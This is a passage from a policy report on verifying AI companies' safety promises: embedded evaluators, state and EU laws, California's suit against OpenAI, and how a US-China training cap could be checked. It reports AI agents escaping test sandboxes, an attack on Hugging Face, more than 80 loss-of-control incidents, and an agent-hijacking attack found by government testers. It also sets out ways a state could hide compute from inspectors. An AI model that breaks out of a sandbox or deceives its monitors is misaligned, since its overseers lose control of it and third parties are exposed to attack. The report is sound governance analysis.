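Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. The reasoning is that large banks and AI companies both know their own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Krell thinks it works against the company, since large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

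The larger difference between bank examiners and METR is in their powers. An American bank can't choose its examiners, decide which employees they may meet, or send them home after six weeks. The law entitles examiners to see the bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it, or remove its executives. If METR found a dangerous practice at Anthropic, the most it could do would be to publish a critical report, possibly with redactions.

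METR is freer than bank examiners in one respect, because it can tell the public what it thinks, while their findings about a particular bank are normally confidential. An embedded evaluator makes a breach more likely to become public, but the consequences for the company depend on how customers, investors and lawmakers react, and are very small if they ignore the report.

Examiners with legal powers can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had noticed many of its weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them in time. Evaluators who can't force a company to make changes would probably do worse if the company didn't want to listen.

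### Government testers and the other signatories

Governments have also tested frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and with Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when it combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

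Government testers can therefore find serious problems that a company has missed. But they mostly examine a model or product, while embedded evaluators can also look at how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own rules. A government would need both kinds of access to tell whether a company was keeping its safety promises, and under voluntary agreements the company can refuse either.

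Less is known about outside evaluation at the accord's other four signatories. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in early 2026 and let it test their most capable internal models and read the raw text in which the models reason before answering. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind and xAI also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Supporting a slowdown or giving evaluators access to a model for a month is a much smaller commitment than letting them work inside the company.

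The embedded program at OpenAI is too new to judge by its findings. Transluce's pilot runs from early December into January. Apollo's four-month term would end around March 2027 if it began when OpenAI announced the program. The other companies must hire their auditors by December 31, before they can see what either team publishes.

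## Laws that turn safety promises into duties

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw. A law can take that choice away from a company without telling it how to build a model, by making it illegal for the company to ignore the safety document it wrote for itself.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

The most direct way to turn a safety promise into a legal duty is to pass a statute that requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The company still chooses most of what goes into the framework. But if the framework promises a test for biological risks before every release and the company skips the test, it has broken state law.

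A government can also accept an industry code as a way of complying with a statute. The European Union's AI Act gives developers some broadly worded duties, and a separate Code of Practice describes in detail how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the regulator in some other way that it meets them.

State and federal laws against deceptive business claims can also apply when a company breaks a safety promise, but a company can protect itself by promising less. SB 53 deals with this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and, Fortune reports, by banning misleading statements about whether they comply with it.

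Negligence law relies on victims to bring claims. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a real loss. Common industry practice helps a court decide what counts as careless. Wildeford cites legal research that applies negligence law to AI. In one scenario, a company's careless development leads to a computer worm that does widespread damage. In another, the company fails to take reasonable precautions against criminals.

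But following the rest of the industry isn't always a defense. In 1928, two American tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs lacked working radios that would have warned their crews of the weather, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An appeals court still held the owner liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer that skips an obvious test could also be held liable, even if its rivals skip it too.

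Negligence law is much less useful for the worst disasters. The victims of an engineered epidemic would struggle to prove that one chatbot's answers caused it, and even if they succeeded, the developer couldn't pay for all the damage. Companies may also write vaguer promises if they expect victims to use them as evidence in court.

Regulators can sometimes get binding promises when a company needs their permission for something else. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. He cleared it after OpenAI signed a binding agreement that provided for an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Such an agreement binds only the company that signed it, but a state can negotiate one in months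 without passing a law.

### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws on frontier AI are similar, partly because legislators coordinated and the same few companies advised all of them. The most detailed comparison is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each law requires developers to assess severe risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework, from which they may remove sensitive details. The laws define a catastrophe narrowly, as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

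| | Developers covered | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside evaluation | Who receives reports or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Those with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue of about $500 million or more | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | The state emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue |
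| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of covered models, with separate duties for their evaluators | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Compulsory, every year from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Those with a model trained on at least 10^25 FLOP, or one that the EU's AI Office designates | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Code requires it, with exceptions | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |

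SB 53 carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore prohibits a company from secretly ignoring its framework but allows it to weaken the framework publicly. A company accused of breaking its framework can also argue that the wording was ambiguous, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Before SB 53, the company's own reading was effectively final, but a court could now settle such an argument.

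The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is also narrow. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require it to report the attack.

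It is hard to tell which developers these laws cover. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that California's law would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies often keep the compute behind their newest models secret. A regulator who relied on the same estimates wouldn't know that Anthropic or Google had crossed the threshold unless they said so, which means that a legal threshold also needs verification.

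New York's first draft required outside evaluations, but the state dropped them after fierce opposition. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Illinois kept them in SB 315, which gives it the strongest verification requirement of the three laws. The first audits are more than a year away. Experience with certified chemical plants suggests that they will add little if auditors only confirm that a company has written procedures.

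Illinois also needs people fit to do the audits, a need that two California bills address. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, called for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. An early version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

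That protection would encourage companies to volunteer for verification, since passing the checks would lower their legal risk. But it also gives certifiers a reason to be lenient, because if several compete for the same few customers, developers will prefer the one whose certificate is easiest to get. People harmed by a certified model may then find it harder to win compensation. The idea depends on the state being willing to withdraw its approval from a lax certifier.

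New York legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before it passed, which may be the law's biggest omission. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers. Such reports matter even more under a law with no inspectors than they did at Peach Bottom.

### The European code and the power behind it

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Its definition of risk is broader than the American one and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

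The European Commission's powers now go well beyond those of any American state regulator of AI. The Commission can demand documents and have its own experts evaluate a model. Unlike an embedded evaluator, it can also order a company to fix a problem, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

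Companies had mostly accepted the Code before anyone could punish them. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey the Act. Mistral signed even though it hadn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The Code requires companies to send the AI Office a framework for any model in the top tier, but lets them publish only a summary or nothing at all.

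Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the Code. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models. The Code asks for independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find qualified people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped draft the Code, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework." The exceptions are sensible for a minor update, but it may be easy for a company to claim that it couldn't find anyone qualified.

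A company that abandons the Code still has its legal duties under the Act. Chatham House, a British think tank, rightly calls the Code "a highly contested and non-binding instrument" that is vulnerable to political pressure, but it underrates the Act. The Act is vulnerable to that pressure too, and France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for these models during negotiations. Nobody can tell from a list of signatures whether the companies comply, and the Commission has had only a few months to check.

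### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

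The first claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) secure enough to stop them from breaking out. It also says OpenAI claimed to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state argues these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

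The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. The state argues that testing dangerous models without proper safeguards threatens everyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In 2017 a California appeals court held three manufacturers liable for creating a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. The case against OpenAI could be harder to win because much of the harm the state fears hasn't happened yet, whereas the lead paint was still on people's walls.

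Some of the facts aren't in dispute. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, outside investigators counted the agents that took part, and OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring didn't cover every test. The state still has to prove that the company's assurances were misleading, which may depend on their exact wording. Saying that OpenAI "monitors its models" is easier to defend than saying that it monitors every test. Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents." The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

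The state wants a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI return money and give up profits it gained unfairly. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it oversees.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His first point is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too, but it is a weak answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people about the problem. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November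 22 (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), but no court has ruled on either claim.

Before suing, Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. If this is accurate, the three researchers whom OpenAI invited in for six days saw far more than a state with the legal power to demand documents. A court can eventually force OpenAI to hand over the rest, but that may take months or years. A regulator with a permanent right to inspect would have both legal power and quick access.

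The case could also make developers less candid. OpenAI gave the state the most damaging number in the case, so another developer might conclude that it's safer not to count its incidents. A law requiring every developer to keep and report the same records would reduce that temptation, because a company could get into trouble for failing to count.

### Whether the fines are large enough

The penalties in these laws provide actual figures for L, the loss from being caught, in the condition p × L ≥ G. The gain from cheating, G, is still partly a guess.

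Suppose that skipping a safety test lets a developer release a model 60 days early, and that the model adds 10 percent to its revenue during that time. If R is the company's yearly revenue, the gain is

G = 0.10 × R × 60/365 ≈ 0.016 × R.

For a company with revenue of $500 million, about the smallest that SB 53 covers, the gain from a violation, G, is $8.2 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so it couldn't deter this company even if detection were certain. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would gain about $660 million, and the same penalty would be less than one six-hundredth of that. New York's $3 million limit for repeat violations is also smaller than either gain.

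The European fine grows with the company. At 3 percent of revenue, the condition becomes

p × 0.03 × R ≥ 0.016 × R,

so the company complies if the chance of detection, p, is at least about 0.55. Revenue cancels out, and the result is the same for any company large enough that 3 percent of its revenue exceeds €15 million. But if the test would have taken 120 days, the gain rises to 3.3 percent of revenue, and even the maximum fine is too small. These sums exaggerate the temptation somewhat, because extra sales aren't all profit. They also exaggerate the deterrent, since regulators rarely impose the maximum.

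California's older law might cost a company far more than its new one. The penalty is $2,500 per violation, but no statute limits the number of violations, so the total depends on what the court counts. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If it instead counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californian users, again against both defendants, the total would be $5 billion. The second method is plausible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

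In serious cases, an order to stop is a stronger threat than any of these fines, as it was at Peach Bottom. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market resembles the power to close a reactor, and a California judge could order OpenAI to stop certain tests until it makes them safe. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power over a model. It mainly raises p, by creating documents that outsiders can compare with a company's behavior and by protecting employees who notice a difference.

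### The bill that Congress didn't pass

On September 29, 2026, the day the White House accord was signed, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he asked for unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and its failure doesn't show how many senators opposed it.

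Despite the timing, the accord probably wasn't the main reason Congress hadn't acted. Cruz had been negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early that same morning that those talks were at a standstill and that the committee wouldn't act before the November election. The accord may have made it easier to leave the talks stalled, by taking pressure off Congress.

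The federal government could also weaken the state laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. Such a law could improve safety if the federal government used its power, but if it didn't, the country would lose the state laws and gain little.

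Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal bill that was still before Congress in mid-November. Their support makes sense even on selfish grounds, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules and would bind their competitors too.

### The case against binding rules

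Opponents of new rules reasonably point out that much harmful conduct is already illegal. Wildeford describes a political consultant who used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million without needing a law on AI voices. The California suit may be another example, but both cases began only after the harm was done.

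Rules can also do harm that the people who write them may not notice. Wildeford argues that driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers but that strict standards have slowed their spread, which means more crashes in the meantime. Similar delays to medical AI could lead to deaths. SB 53 is probably a small burden by comparison, because it covers only companies with large revenues and mostly requires them to publish and follow policies that many already have. Compulsory approval before every release would be a much larger burden, especially if the agency had too few experts. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

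Companies also object that disclosure exposes trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued Bonta over a different California law, which requires developers to reveal what data they used to train their models. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This objection is stronger against publication than against confidential inspection, because a regulator can check a company's promise without revealing its secrets to competitors.

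A more serious problem is that these laws can become outdated. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. New York's legislators responded by adding to their bill models made through distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. They later removed the clause because developers could build small, dangerous models in other ways. Europe's approach seems better because the AI Office can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, so legislators don't have to predict the next training method.

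One objection to strict rules is that they would let China, which doesn't share them, take the lead in AI. This objection has some force against rules that slow training. It has less against disclosure requirements, which take little time to meet, or market rules like Europe's, which apply equally to Chinese and American developers that sell there. However, none of these laws, including SB 53, applies to a Chinese company that stays out of Western markets, even if it builds the most dangerous model.

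CSIS finds that state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding proposals failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. Critics who want stronger laws complain that the ones that passed only copy what companies were already doing. Such laws can still affect laggards, because some companies don't yet do what the best ones do voluntarily. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

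The greater risk is that companies weaken their promises to make them easier to keep. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It gave other reasons, and the law may have played no part. But a company that kept such a promise in its framework would now face a legal penalty for breaking it, a risk that companies without the promise avoid. A legislature could remove this disadvantage by writing a few minimum requirements into the statute, such as which dangers every developer must test for and who must see the results before a release.

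## A limit on AI training between the United States and China, and how it could be checked

California's law doesn't cover a Chinese developer that stays out of Western markets, and Chinese law doesn't cover a developer in San Francisco, so limiting both would require an agreement between the two governments. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other about accidents, but neither committed to smaller models or slower training.

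### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Of the two, only the United States backed a statement on severe risks at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and only China backed a broader statement at the one after that, in Paris in February 2025. None of these texts limited what anyone could build or gave anyone the job of checking. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, exempts national security and doesn't include China.

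Direct talks have gone a little further. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold new AI safety talks. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that September produced the first written results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence," while China's announcement uses the term "AI."

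| Subject | What the governments said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both agreed to it, with another session due by the end of November | Written, from both |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Both agreed to set one up | Written, from both |
| Sharing ways to test models before release | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected it | A speech by one side |
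| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the presidents had agreed on it | Oral, from one side |
| A limit on AI training | Nothing | None |

The point about military AI came from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi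 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new promise.

The incident channel is more concrete but wasn't working yet in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that officials still relied mostly on calling one another directly. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the two sides have defined an "incident" and who will staff each end. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The agents' government would want to assure the other that this wasn't an attack, but an attacking government would send the same message. The channel would be much more useful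 if the two sides agreed in advance on what evidence to send with a warning, such as the agents' activity records.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue in September. The date of the next round was November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. No outcome seems to have been announced. In early December, Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). That would be their fourth meeting of the year.

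### Why neither government wants to slow down

The American objection is that the US lead in AI protects the country. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent calls American AI labs "our shield" against foreign systems and says there is "no turning back." Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" during his visit to Shenzhen. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks may be compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents, though he hasn't said so.

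China's objection is less clear. Asked about Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that threat narratives and "malicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. He didn't say whether China would slow down if others did. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that *Global Times*, a state media outlet, was blunter and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook."

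The suspicion has some basis. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains, and the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. Chinese officials could easily mistake a safety limit for another export control.

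An equal cap would also affect the two countries unequally. The leader would have to stop at the cap while the other country caught up, which gives Washington a reason to refuse. But a cap on each training run would not limit the number of runs, so the country with more chips could still train more models and serve more users. Beijing might therefore think the cap favored the Americans. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

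Whether anyone could check compliance with such a treaty still matters now, because the equipment for doing so would take years to develop and neither government is likely to accept a limit that its rival could secretly ignore.

### What a cap would have to catch

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody in either country may use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. California uses the same number to decide which developers its law covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four of them cap training compute, and the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest.

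An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its best. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. A run at the cap then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer that wants to finish in 90 days needs some 32,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), which gives the power in the last column.

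| Cap (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW |

A cheater can also use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days with 10,000 chips and almost eight years with 1,000, so a small secret site is not much of a threat to this cap, at least with today's training methods. But a site with 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so a stricter cap is harder to verify.

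Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three parts, and the cap fails if any one of them does. New chips have to go to sites that inspectors monitor, those sites have to obey the cap, and inspectors have to find any chips that a country is hiding.

### Counting the chips

The first part is promising because few companies make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces nearly all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at each step could record a chip's serial number and follow the chip to a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would be good enough today, partly because governments could halt production at a handful of plants if it failed.

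Sales records are less reliable than factory records because a buyer can use a front company, resell the chips or lose track of a shipment.

The bigger gap is in chips that companies have already sold. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. Some of the rest belong to known Chinese companies or smaller firms elsewhere, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is enough for about 30 simultaneous hidden runs at the cap. Ruling out even one would require an inventory accurate to within 0.16 percent, and no public inventory is close to that accurate.

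TSMC has no record of chips that China designs and makes itself. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Chinese companies order few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because they are building their own supply chain, though he thinks they are "many years behind." American export controls probably slow Chinese AI now, but they also encourage a domestic industry whose chips only inspectors inside Chinese factories could count.

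Other countries would have to cooperate too. In November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement in favor of international rules on military AI. The Dutch foreign minister also objected to an American bill to tighten restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Netherlands, home to the equipment maker ASML, may prefer a limit that the United States and China both accept to one that Washington imposes.

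### Checking the sites that a country declares

Each government would then give the other a list of its declared sites, with the number of chips at each one, their serial numbers and their power supply. The list alone would not prove compliance, but it would give inspectors specific claims to check. If they later found a listed chip in an unlisted building, the country that declared it would have to explain why. The method needs no new technology, but a country could evade it by leaving a site off the list.

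Inspectors can count the chips in a hall in a few days, but finding out what the chips are doing takes longer. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict regime in which inspectors have constant access at first and rely on sealed cameras and on sensors outside the chips that measure power and network traffic. Where doubt remains, the operator switches the chips off and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient, and it probably is. However, they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. These halls contain model weights and perhaps military work, and states have kept weapons inspectors out of similarly sensitive sites.

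Less intrusive methods use records that data centers already keep. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative," and puts cloud companies' billing data in the "currently deployable" group. Billing data shows who used how many chips for how long, but it doesn't cover companies that own their chips, and a state that wanted to cheat could order an operator to falsify it. Software that recognizes AI training from its pattern of power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators in those tests weren't trying to fool it, and nobody has systematically tested it on operators who were. Even with honest operators, wrongly flagging 5 percent of 10,000 permitted jobs would produce 500 false alarms.

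A better source might be the chips themselves. Ansari compares three designs for a meter that counts a chip's operations:

- The H100 already has counters, which engineers use to find faults. Adapting them is cheapest, but an owner who controls the chip's basic software could probably tamper with them.
- A separate processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters or leaves the chip. It is easier to protect, though nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.
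- Chipmakers could scatter thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which stops working without a valid license. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, this would take up only about half a percent of an H100. The weakness is that no single seal protects them all.

None of these is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature, for a total of at least five and a half years. Ansari also argues that a meter can be breakable as long as it shows that someone has broken it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers.

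### What a random check can and can't show

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code computed from the weights that doesn't reveal them.

Suppose that 1 percent of a country's declared chips took part in a forbidden run, and that each of them still has the record. The chance that a random check of 300 chips finds at least one is

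1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

If a forbidden run uses 32,000 chips, they make up 1 percent of the total when the country has declared 3.2 million. If it had declared 10 million, the run would use only 0.32 percent of them, and inspectors would have to check about 930 chips for the same confidence. In general, the number of chips they need to check is about three divided by the fraction of chips used in the smallest run they want to catch. A cheater who trains slowly on few chips is harder to find this way. Even so, checking a thousand chips in a country with millions is quite manageable.

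A fingerprint shows that a chip was training something, but not whether that run was legal. To let inspectors check this, developers under Shavit's scheme keep a transcript of each declared run, with its data, its code and copies of the model at intermediate stages. An inspector repeats the calculation for a few randomly chosen stretches and checks that the results match the transcript. If every fingerprint in the sample belongs to a declared run, and every declared run is under the cap, the declared chips probably weren't used to break the cap. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

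The cap would have to count all the compute already used to train the model a run starts from, as well as the run's own. Otherwise, a developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stop, and begin a "new" run from the finished model with another 6 × 10^25. Each run would be legal, but the resulting model would have had 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training.

The 95 percent figure applies only to declared chips. A chip at an undeclared site can't be sampled, so if a government hid all 32,000 in a tunnel, inspectors could examine every one of its 3.2 million declared chips and find nothing. A larger sample would only make inspectors more confident about the declared chips.

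### Finding the sites that it hides

A large data center is hard to hide from a satellite because it has to get rid of so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling equipment normally found beside a much larger building. One automatic classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its test images but none below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and a 100-chip site fits into a 12-meter shipping container with no unusual cooling on the outside.

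Satellites are available now and can be used without anyone's permission. A site with the 32,000 chips used in a 90-day run is large enough for them to detect, but a state that expects to be watched can put the site underground or inside a steelworks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

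Electricity records can reveal a site that draws the same amount of power day and night. They are available now, but only if the utility hands them over. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power in much the same way, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. A state could disguise its data center as one of these facilities or build it a private power station.

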